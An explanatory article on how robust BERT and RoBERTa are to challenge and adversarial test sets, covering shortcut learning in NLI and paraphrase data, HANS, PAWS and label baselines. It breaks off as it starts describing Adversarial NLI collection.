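# How Robust Pretrained Language Models Are to Adversarial and Counterexample Test Sets

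## What do these tests measure, and why are ordinary test scores not enough?

A pretrained language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of raw text before anyone trains it for a particular job. From about 2018, researchers judged such models mainly by their accuracy on standard collections of labeled sentences, and within a year the best models scored close to people on several of them. Robustness is a separate property, namely how well that accuracy holds up on sentences collected or built in a different way. Most of the early research on robustness used two models, BERT and RoBERTa, and two tasks in which the model judges how the meanings of a pair of sentences relate.

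### The two tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (*neutral*). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) includes the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails "There are animals outdoors," contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," and leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

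The standard is ordinary reading rather than strict logic, with both sentences assumed to describe the same scene. Without that assumption, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" does not contradict "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean," because the sentences could be about different boats.

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Quora, the question-and-answer website, has a practical reason to detect paraphrases because it wants one page per question. It gave the example of two questions about the population of American states, one containing the phrase "most populous state" and the other "has the most people."

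### Where the examples came from

Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) by hiring about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs of an original and a new caption, of which 550,152 are for training. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers labeled the pair without seeing the author's label. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%, so even a perfect reader would not match every label.

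Photo captions are short and concrete, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) looked for harder material. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* took premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government documents. The resulting Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) has 392,702 training pairs. The 387 workers had nearly the same task as before. For each premise, they wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Both corpora are still used, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluated large language models on them.

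Quora users wrote the questions in Quora Question Pairs (QQP) for their own purposes, and the company released over 400,000 labeled pairs. Its first sample had too many duplicates, so Quora added non-duplicates, including some pairs of "related questions" on a similar topic. Quora warned that the dataset does not represent what people ask on the site.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark that combines nine language tasks and ranks systems on a public leaderboard. MNLI and QQP are its two largest tasks. The GLUE version of QQP has about 364,000 training pairs, and 63% of the QQP pairs are non-duplicates.

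### BERT and RoBERTa

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a Transformer, a type of network in which each word's representation can draw on every other word in the input. Training has two stages. The first, pre-training, needs no human labels. The procedure picks 15% of the words or word pieces in a passage, replaces most of them with a blank, and trains the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The network also learns to predict whether the second of two stretches of text really followed the first or came from a random place. The pre-training text was a collection of books plus English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in total.

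The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the model on labeled examples of one task. For NLI, the model takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, with a separator between them. A new output layer turns the network's summary of that sequence into a score for each label, and training adjusts both the new weights and the pre-trained ones. In the larger version of BERT, the summary is a list of 1,024 numbers, so three labels require 3,072 new weights, compared with 340 million pre-trained ones (110 million in the smaller version). Fine-tuning BERT took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

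Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) argued in *RoBERTa* that BERT was badly undertrained. They kept its architecture but dropped the task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive, used larger batches, trained on more examples overall and increased the amount of text from 16 GB to about 160 GB. RoBERTa reached 90.2% accuracy on MNLI development data, compared with 86.6% for the larger BERT model.

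The stages of the RoBERTa experiment suggest that most of its improvement over BERT did not come from the tenfold increase in text. The new training recipe scored 89.0% with roughly the same text BERT used. Adding the other 144 GB raised the score to 89.3%, and training five times longer produced the rest of the gain. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa is therefore not a clean test of the effect of more text, although later work on robustness often used it as one.

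BERT's ordinary test scores are near human level, but they are weak evidence of understanding. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) had crowdworkers answer samples of the GLUE test questions and took the majority vote of five. People scored 92.0% on the MNLI questions from familiar genres, and BERT scored 86.7%. On QQP, BERT scored higher, 89.3% to 80.4%, partly because the workers had only short instructions and 20 practice examples, while BERT had 364,000 training examples. Nangia and Bowman could not find simple instructions that matched Quora's labels. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) later argued that such human baselines are generally unreliable.

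### What a held-out score leaves out

Researchers usually make a test set by collecting one pool of examples, setting some aside at random, and training on the rest. Accuracy on the examples set aside is called *in-distribution accuracy*. A model can't score well on them just by memorizing its training data, but it can by relying on a pattern that runs through the whole pool, because a random split leaves that pattern in both the training and test sets.

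Suppose a model is given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." The right answer is entailment. The model might reach it by working out who paid whom, or by following a much simpler rule that gives "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses this pair to show that a correct answer doesn't reveal which method the model used. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge," the two methods give different answers, because the hypothesis no longer follows but the simpler rule still gives "entailment."

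The link between word overlap and entailment is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. A decision rule that relies on it is a *heuristic*, or shortcut. The altered judge-and-actor pair is a *counterexample* because the shortcut gives it the wrong label. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) call the few counterexamples in a training set *minority examples*.

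A hypothetical example shows how little a shortcut can lower an ordinary test score. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pairs, of which 500 have complete word overlap, and 450 of those 500 are entailments. A model that always answers "entailment" on the high-overlap pairs and answers every other pair correctly makes 50 mistakes and scores 99.5%. On the 50 counterexamples alone, it scores zero, while random guessing between "entailment" and "not entailment" would score about 50%. Results below chance matter so much in this field because difficulty alone should only push a model's score toward chance. To score far below chance, a model has to be wrong in a consistent way, which suggests that it is following a rule.

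McCoy and colleagues observe that when a shortcut usually yields the right output, the training objective does little to favor anything deeper.

*Out-of-distribution accuracy*, measured on examples collected or built differently from the training data, can expose such a rule, but only if the examples differ in a way that makes the rule fail. MNLI's training set covers five of its ten genres, and its "mismatched" test questions come from the other five. BERT scored 85.9% on these, against 86.7% on questions from the training genres. This small drop is weak evidence of generalization because the same pool of workers, doing the same job, wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres, and their writing habits stayed the same when the topics changed.

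### Answering without the premise

Two groups showed how much those habits reveal about the labels by training classifiers on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. NLI is about the relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only one should do little better than always choosing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based on words and two-word sequences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural sentence encoder.

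| Accuracy (%) | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched genres | about 35 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched genres | about 35 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

A classifier can label two thirds of SNLI correctly without reading the premise. On MNLI, its advantage over guessing is smaller but barely shrinks on genres absent from the training data, as one would expect if the advantage comes from how people write hypotheses.

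Background knowledge could account for some of this, since a few hypotheses are implausible whatever the premise. The words that carry the signal suggest a more mundane source. For any word *w* and label *l*, Poliak and colleagues compute

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

the share of the word's occurrences that fall under that label. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word sits near one third for each. In SNLI many words sit far from it. Gururangan and colleagues, with a related measure, found that "nobody," "no" and "never" signal contradiction, because negating the premise is a quick way to write something false. So does "sleeping," which contradicts nearly any activity, and so does "cat," probably because the photo collection is full of dogs. Entailed hypotheses favor vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors." Both appear in the two-dogs example in the SNLI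 instructions, which probably primed the workers.

Length also helps predict the label. Half of the neutral hypotheses in SNLI have nine or more words and punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers evidently produced entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. This pattern encourages the overlap shortcut, in which a model predicts entailment because the two sentences share words.

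An NLI dataset doesn't have to let models predict labels from the hypothesis alone. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and on four of them it did no better than always guessing the most common label. Wang and colleagues included in GLUE a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, which experts made by lightly editing real sentences. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 32.7% and 36.4% on it, about what random guessing would give.

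To test whether models given both premise and hypothesis rely on clues in the hypothesis, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three pre-BERT NLI systems scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On the matched part of MNLI, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap is consistent with reliance on these clues but doesn't prove it, because the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. Even the 64.1% score is well above the one third expected from guessing, so the system was getting some information from the premise.

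Cleaning the data afterwards turned out to be difficult because it can create new shortcuts. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word predict that the answer is *not* contradiction.

The problem also occurs when large language models, rather than crowdworkers, write the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the experiment on three such datasets, and hypothesis-only classifiers again did well. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses transferred better to another model's than to SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns of their own.

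QQP labels can also be predicted from how often questions appear in the dataset. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) gave a classifier no text, only three counts: how often each of the two questions occurs, and how many other questions appear in pairs with both. It reached 79.6% accuracy on a test set where guessing gives 50%, compared with 82.6% for a neural network that read the questions. This is probably because Quora supplemented its sample with "related questions", which may occur only once or twice. A model that reads only the text can still pick up the effect of these counts. When Zhang and colleagues paired each training question with itself, their network gave lower duplicate scores to questions that had occurred only once, even though every pair was identical.

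### Building a test that the shortcut fails

A *challenge set* is a test set on which a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers. Researchers build challenge sets in three main ways, which differ in how much the builder must know beforehand.

Rules or templates are useful for building a test set when researchers already have a particular shortcut in mind. McCoy and colleagues generated their set, HANS, by filling sentence patterns with nouns and verbs. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, swapped words within real sentences, so that "flights from New York to Florida" becomes "flights from Florida to New York," and had people judge the results. Such a set can show clearly whether a model relies on that shortcut, but it doesn't test for others.

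Test builders who don't have a particular weakness in mind can ask people to write examples that fool a model, then keep the ones that succeed. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) did this over three rounds, with a new model after each. This method can reveal weaknesses that nobody predicted, but the examples depend on which model the writers were trying to fool.

The remaining method is to make small edits to existing test items. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), experts wrote close variants of an item, and a model counted as consistent only if it labeled every variant correctly.

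All of these tests differ from another line of research also called "adversarial," in which a program adds typos or swaps in near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. These attacks assume that the edits preserve the meaning, and therefore the correct label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a well-known attack on classification and entailment models. Such attacks look for models that change their answer when the meaning stays the same, whereas the judge-and-actor pair catches models that miss a change in meaning.

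The assumption that adversarial edits preserve meaning is also doubtful. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) combined human ratings of word substitutions with a probability estimate for four attacks on BERT, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks it analyzed had changed the meaning. Much of BERT's apparent fragility therefore came from flaws in the tests. This criticism does not apply to challenge sets such as PAWS, because human raters judged the new pairs instead of reusing the old labels.

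## How do models fail when word overlap is misleading?

Much of the evidence that BERT relied on word overlap comes from two challenge sets published in 2019, HANS for inference and PAWS for paraphrase. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In PAWS, the two sentences in each pair contain the same or nearly the same words in a different order. Overlap is therefore high whatever the right answer is, so a model that relies on it will do well on one label and badly on the other.

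### Three versions of the shortcut

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI follow one or more of three rules. One is the *lexical overlap* heuristic, the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. It gives the wrong answer in the judge-and-actor example, and also when the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctors."

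The *subsequence* heuristic is the assumption that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words. "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer," but "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced," even though the premise contains that exact phrase.

The *constituent* heuristic applies only to stretches of words that form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept," so the heuristic works there. It fails for "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist," which leaves open whether the actor slept.

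The heuristics are nested, because every grammatical unit in these sentences is an unbroken stretch of words, and every unbroken stretch consists of words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore make all the mistakes that the two narrower heuristics produce. To keep the groups separate, McCoy and colleagues wrote the examples for each heuristic so that none also fell under a narrower one. In the lexical overlap group, for instance, the hypothesis never appears as an unbroken stretch of the premise.

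Each rule also suits a particular kind of model. A model that ignores word order can use only overlap, one that reads words in sequence might rely on subsequences, and one that works from a parse tree (a diagram of the sentence's grammatical units) might rely on constituents. McCoy and colleagues tested a model of each kind, along with the smaller version of BERT.

### Building HANS

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template where it fails has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V," where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran." HANS contains 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates, for a total of 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

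Some of the sentences are stilted, but templates let McCoy and colleagues control other clues. If HANS had paired "The student read the book" with "The book read the student," a model could have rejected the hypothesis simply because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore took the core vocabulary from an earlier study in which every noun was a plausible subject for every verb and a plausible object for every transitive verb. When a template needed other words, they checked the additions by hand.

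HANS also controls for what a model could have learned about individual verbs by using only those that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction its templates require. For example, recognizing that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer" requires knowing that a clause can follow "believed." A model that had seen the verb only in sentences like "I believed the man" could not fairly be expected to know this.

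MNLI has three labels, while HANS has only two, *entailment* and *non-entailment*, because contradiction and neutral are hard to separate in many of its pairs. One example is the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge." The actor may have returned the favor, which points to neutral, but most readers would take the premise to suggest that the actor did not, which points to contradiction. McCoy and colleagues let each model choose among its usual three labels and counted both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment.

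This merging could have made the models look worse than they were. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 40% and the other two labels 30% each. Its top choice is entailment, even though it puts 60% on the hypothesis not following. McCoy and colleagues found that adding those two probabilities together made little difference, because the models almost always gave more than half the probability to a single label. Training the models on two labels from the start didn't help much either.

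### What the overall score hides

All four models scored far above chance on MNLI but failed on HANS in the same direction. The last column of the table is the average of the six HANS columns.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
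| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

The results by label show that the models were not guessing, which the overall column alone could not rule out. BERT was right on at least 95% of the pairs in each entailment group but on at most 16% in each non-entailment group. Picking one of the three MNLI labels at random would score about 67% on the non-entailment pairs, because two of the three labels would count as correct.

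BERT got few of these pairs right, and its accuracy varied with sentence structure. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge." It scored 39% on pairs with conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor."

That 39% overstates BERT's performance, because BERT was also less likely to answer "entailment" for conjunctions when entailment was correct. HANS includes several constructions in two versions, one where the hypothesis follows and one where it doesn't. For these, it is fairer to measure how much BERT's answers changed between the two versions. A model that understood the sentences would answer "entailment" 100% of the time in the first column below and never in the second.

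| How often BERT answered "entailment" (%) | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sentences | 100 | 100 |
| Main clause next to an "although" or "unless" clause | 100 | 100 |
| Adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably" | 100 | 92 |
| Relative clauses, such as "the actors that danced" | 99 | 82 |
| Clause after a verb such as "remembered" or "said" | 99 | 78 |
| Prepositional phrases, such as "behind the manager" | 100 | 75 |
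| Conjunctions | 77 | 61 |
| Clause after a word such as "because" or "unless" | 100 | 50 |

For conjunctions the difference is only 16 points. BERT did best on clauses that follow words like "because" and "unless," where it had evidently learned some of the difference between stating a fact and stating a condition. For example, "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entails neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced. BERT rejected the first kind of conclusion about half the time and never rejected the second kind.

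BERT did worse on subsequence cases than on constituent cases, even though the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the particular subsequence templates may be harder, or that BERT may follow the subsequence heuristic but make exceptions for some clauses.

### Why BERT ignored the word order

McCoy and colleagues think BERT failed mostly because training on MNLI never taught it to use information about who did what to whom, not because it can't represent that information. They cite earlier work in which the same BERT model did well at matching verbs with their subjects. That task requires telling a subject from an object, the distinction BERT failed to use in the swapped pairs. They doubt that fine-tuning on MNLI erased this ability, because it involves far less text than pre-training.

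A model's design still matters to some extent. SPINN, which receives a parse tree as input, scored 6% on the subsequence counterexamples and 11% on the constituent ones, compared with 2% and 1% for ESIM. Both were trained on the same MNLI examples, so these must contain some evidence against the heuristics, and SPINN could use it when ESIM could not. This comparison can't show whether BERT's advantage on the lexical overlap group comes from its design or its pre-training.

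All the sentence pairs in HANS have complete word overlap, so there are no low-overlap pairs for comparison. Overlap is the obvious explanation for why the models answered "entailment," but the sentences are also short and slightly odd, which might have had the same effect.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used MNLI's own sentences to test whether classifiers rely on word overlap. They used a large language model to find surface patterns that correlate with particular labels, and kept ten, including three forms of word overlap that correlate with entailment. The language model then rewrote MNLI pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. If a classifier's probability for the associated label fell, the classifier had presumably been relying on the pattern. Removing each of the three overlap patterns lowered the probability that the smaller versions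 of both BERT and RoBERTa assigned to entailment.

A human reviewer judged that only 45 of 50 rewritten inference pairs kept their original label. Many rewrites also removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one pattern. Still, the experiment supports the overlap explanation without relying on the artificial sentences in HANS.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran HANS again. Their BERT models averaged 52.4% overall and between 1.4% and 9.5% on the three non-entailment groups, so the original failure is easy to reproduce with later software. Others report higher averages for the same size of BERT, with 61.1% from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, and 62.5% from Tu and colleagues. The length of fine-tuning probably explains some of the difference. McCoy's setup, as *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes it, uses three passes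 through the training data, and continuing beyond ten raises HANS scores significantly. The exact 2019 numbers are therefore results of one way of training BERT, not a fixed limit of the model.

### People make different mistakes

A model's low score on HANS would mean less if people also found the sentences confusing. McCoy and colleagues collected judgments from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and from three linguists who had not heard of the project. Each worker judged 57 HANS pairs and ten very easy control pairs, such as a sentence paired with itself. Of 200 workers, 105 got at least one control wrong, and the researchers discarded their answers. The remaining 95 scored 76%, while the linguists scored 97%.

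The crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS, well below the 92% that people scored on MNLI in Nangia and Bowman's study, so HANS is harder for people too. Some of its sentences are of a type that psychologists use in experiments because readers tend to misread them. In one experiment, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic." Some then answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin, although the sentence means only that he played something while the violin gathered dust.

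The crowdworkers scored 75% when the right answer was entailment and 77% when it was non-entailment, while BERT averaged about 97% and 12% on the same two groups. People who assumed that shared words mean entailment would show a similar imbalance to BERT's, so inattention and difficult grammar better explain most of the crowdworkers' mistakes.

Crowdworkers and linguists scored differently enough that it is hard to name a single human baseline. The linguists' score is a reasonable estimate of what careful readers can do, although it comes from three people who each judged one example from each of 114 sentence types. The crowdworkers spent about nine seconds on each pair, so their score is closer to how ordinary readers perform when reading quickly.

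### Making paraphrase pairs from real sentences

HANS sentences are short and formulaic. PAWS has more varied language because Zhang and colleagues built it from real Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. Tu and colleagues found that the longer sentence in a pair averages 20.7 words in PAWS and 9.2 in HANS.

Word overlap often predicts the correct label in QQP, a dataset of question pairs for paraphrase detection. Among pairs with exactly the same words, 80% are paraphrases, such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" Utama and colleagues measured the strength of this shortcut with a simple classifier that was given only word-overlap features. It labeled almost 80% of the QQP training pairs correctly. The shortcut is more effective in QQP than in MNLI, as the classifier was correct with more than 80% confidence on 53% of QQP pairs but only 12% of MNLI pairs.

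Zhang and colleagues needed pairs with the same words but different meanings, and they wanted the new sentences to sound natural. Their word-swapping method has four steps:

1. A program labels each word with its part of speech and marks names of people, places and organizations. The sequence of labels becomes a template.
2. The program fills the template from left to right with the sentence's own words. It uses each word once and puts it only in a slot with a matching label. In "Flights from New York to Florida," either place name can fill either place slot.
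3. After each slot, a language model estimates how probable each partial sentence is, and the program keeps the 100 best. Computer scientists call this procedure *beam search*. Here it is "constrained" because the template limits the choices.
4. The program takes the best complete sentence other than the original and keeps it only if it is not much less probable than the original.

For the last step, Zhang and colleagues compared the logarithms of the probabilities. With *s* as the original sentence and *s′* as the new one, they required

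LM(*s′*) ≥ LM(*s*) − 3.0.

If these are natural logarithms, the new sentence can be at most about 20 times less probable than the original. They chose the threshold by hand to balance sentence quality against quantity. They also removed nearly all pairs that only reordered a list, as in "A and B" and "B and A." Only about 3% of candidates passed the automatic filters.

For the Quora material, annotators then checked 16,280 generated questions without seeing the originals. They accepted 10,699, corrected 3,626 and rejected 1,955. Five raters judged whether each remaining pair was a paraphrase, and individual raters agreed with the majority 92.0% of the time.

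Zhang and colleagues kept only the 12,665 pairs on which at least four of the five raters agreed. In one pair they left out, the first question was why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second reversed the centuries. Three raters said the questions differed in meaning and two said they didn't.

Rater agreement on the remaining pairs was 95.8%. This is the closest PAWS-QQP has to a human baseline, but it isn't a test score like the ones for HANS, because the raters helped define the right answers and Zhang and colleagues had already removed the pairs on which raters disagreed most. It still suggests that the remaining pairs have clear answers for people.

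### Back translation and balanced labels

Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning. The raters judged 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs to be non-paraphrases. If the dataset had contained only such pairs, models could have learned a new shortcut of labeling every pair with reordered words "not a paraphrase."

To produce more paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues translated sentences into German and back into English. They took the five best translations in each direction, producing up to 25 new versions of a sentence. They kept versions that used nearly the same words as the original, but allowed some replacements, such as "founded" for "formed."

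They also wanted the words to move around, so they measured the *inversion rate*. The procedure matches each word in one sentence with the same word in the other and looks at every possible pair of matches. A pair is *crossed* if its two words appear in opposite orders in the two sentences. For *n* matched words,

inversion rate = crossed pairs / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2].

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" share five items, counting "New York" as one, which form ten pairs. The three pairs formed from "New York," "to" and "Florida" change order, so the rate is 3/10, or 0.3. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the measure with an example that has six matched words. Nine of its 15 pairs change order, so the rate is 9/15, or 0.6.

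They sampled the back translations so that at least half had a rate above 0.02. This threshold is low, since four crossed pairs are enough in a sentence with 20 matched words, so it mostly ensured that many of the paraphrases involved some reordering. Raters judged 94.9% of the 26,897 pairs from this method to be paraphrases.

The final step combined the two sources. Suppose *s₂* is a swapped version of sentence *s₁*, and *s₁′* is a back translation of it. Raters have compared each new sentence with *s₁*, and simple rules then give a label for *s₂* and *s₁′*:

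- If both are paraphrases of *s₁*, they are paraphrases of each other.
- If exactly one is a paraphrase of *s₁*, they are not paraphrases of each other.
- If neither is a paraphrase of *s₁*, their relation is unknown, and Zhang and colleagues left the pair out.

These rules add non-paraphrases whose wording comes partly from back translation, so a model can't get the answer just by recognizing which method produced a sentence. In the resulting Wikipedia set, PAWS-Wiki, 44.2% of the 65,401 pairs are paraphrases. Google Research's *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* later introduced a multilingual version based on this set, with evaluation pairs that people translated into six other languages.

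Zhang and colleagues did not balance the Quora set, PAWS-QQP, this way. The translation system handled Quora questions poorly, so they used only swapped pairs. They put 11,988 pairs into a training set and kept 677 for evaluation, most of which are non-paraphrases. Most published PAWS results for models trained on QQP come from those 677 pairs.

### Models trained on QQP

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP and tested them on both QQP and PAWS-QQP. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, compares the words and two-word sequences in each sentence. BiLSTM reads each sentence in order, and DIIN compares the sentences word by word. Two others, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, also appear in the HANS experiment.

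| Trained on QQP only | QQP accuracy (%) | PAWS-QQP accuracy (%) | PAWS-QQP area under precision-recall curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 27.1 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 26.9 |
| Decomposable Attention | 87.8 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 35.1 |

BERT was the best of the six on QQP but was no better than the much simpler BiLSTM on PAWS-QQP. It treated "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as the same question. A separate experiment in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) gave almost the same result, about 91.3% on QQP and 32.2% on the 677 PAWS-QQP pairs. None of the larger models that Tu and colleagues trained on QQP averaged above 43% on PAWS-QQP.

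BERT again gives the same answer to most examples, this time labeling PAWS pairs as paraphrases. Utama and colleagues trained it on QQP five times, and its accuracy averaged 96.9% on the PAWS paraphrases and 9.8% on the non-paraphrases. This imbalance is close to the one in BERT's HANS results, although PAWS tests a different task and uses much more natural sentences.

### What a model scores by always giving the same answer

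Overall scores on HANS and PAWS-QQP are not comparable because the two sets have different proportions of each label. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022) explains that a model that relied fully on the shortcut would answer "entailment" or "paraphrase" every time. Such a model would score 50% on HANS, where the labels are equally common, while its score on PAWS-QQP would equal the share of pairs that are paraphrases.

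*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) reports that always choosing the more common label on PAWS-QQP gives 71.8% accuracy. That label is "not a paraphrase," so 486 of the 677 pairs are not paraphrases and the other 191 (28.2%) are.

The share of paraphrases among all 12,665 PAWS-QQP pairs is slightly higher, at 31.3%, and is the wrong baseline for the 677 evaluation pairs. One likely reason is that annotators sometimes "corrected" a swapped sentence back into the original, which produced a pair of identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues removed these pairs from the evaluation data but left them in the training data, where they make up about 8% and presumably count as paraphrases.

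| Accuracy (%) | HANS | PAWS-QQP (677 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" or "paraphrase" | 50.0 | 28.2 |
| Always "non-entailment" or "not a paraphrase" | 50.0 | 71.8 |
| Random choice between two answers | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT in the original experiments | 55 | 33.5 |

BERT scores much lower on PAWS-QQP (33.5%) than on HANS (55%), but both scores are only about five points above what following the shortcut alone would give. On PAWS-QQP, 33.5% is 227 correct answers out of 677. If BERT got all 191 paraphrases right, it also got 36 of the 486 non-paraphrases right, or about 7%. This roughly agrees with the results by label from Utama and colleagues, whose accuracies on paraphrases and non-paraphrases would give an overall score of about 34% on the same pairs.

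The baselines also affect how to interpret improvements. A model can raise its PAWS-QQP accuracy by answering "not a paraphrase" more often, without getting better at telling which pairs are paraphrases. This could explain a rise from 33% to 60%, which would still be below the 71.8% that a model gets by always answering "not a paraphrase". On HANS, answering "non-entailment" more often improves overall accuracy only if the model switches to that answer more often on pairs where it is correct than on pairs where it is wrong.

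### Whether a different threshold would help

Accuracy also depends on a cutoff. A paraphrase model gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a paraphrase. A model might score every PAWS pair above 0.5 because of the shared words, but still score the true paraphrases slightly higher than the rest. It would have useful information about word order, but its accuracy at the 0.5 cutoff would not show this.

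The area under the precision-recall curve measures that information without fixing a cutoff. *Precision* is the share of pairs labeled paraphrases that are paraphrases, and *recall* is the share of all true paraphrases that the model labels correctly. If a model labeled 100 of the 677 pairs paraphrases and 40 of them were, its precision would be 40% and its recall 40/191, or 21%. Moving the cutoff from high to low traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it summarizes how well the model ranks the pairs. *TRUE* (2022), which evaluates methods for checking factual consistency and includes PAWS-Wiki among its datasets, uses the area under a related curve because that measure also needs no fixed cutoff.

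A perfect ranking gives an area of 100%, and a random one gives roughly the share of true paraphrases, about 28% for the 677 pairs. BERT's 35.1% is a little better than random, so its ranking contained some useful information, but no cutoff would have made it a good paraphrase detector.

ESIM had the highest accuracy of the six models on PAWS-QQP, at 38.9%, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 26.9%, no better than a random ranking. Its higher accuracy therefore probably came from answering "not a paraphrase" more often rather than from recognizing which pairs were paraphrases.

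On PAWS-Wiki, a random ranking would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 44%, because paraphrases are more common there than in PAWS-QQP. DIIN, trained only on QQP, reached 46.0%, compared with 95.2% on QQP itself. Its higher score on PAWS-Wiki than on PAWS-QQP therefore reflects the larger share of paraphrases more than any better ability to identify them in Wikipedia sentences.

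## How do models fail on examples that people wrote to fool them?

HANS and PAWS each test for a shortcut that their builders already suspected. For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues instead paid writers to find a model's weaknesses.

### One round of collection

Each round had five steps:

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk received a short passage, which served as the premise, and a target label.
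2. The worker wrote a hypothesis to fit that label, and the screen showed the probability the model gave to each of the three labels.
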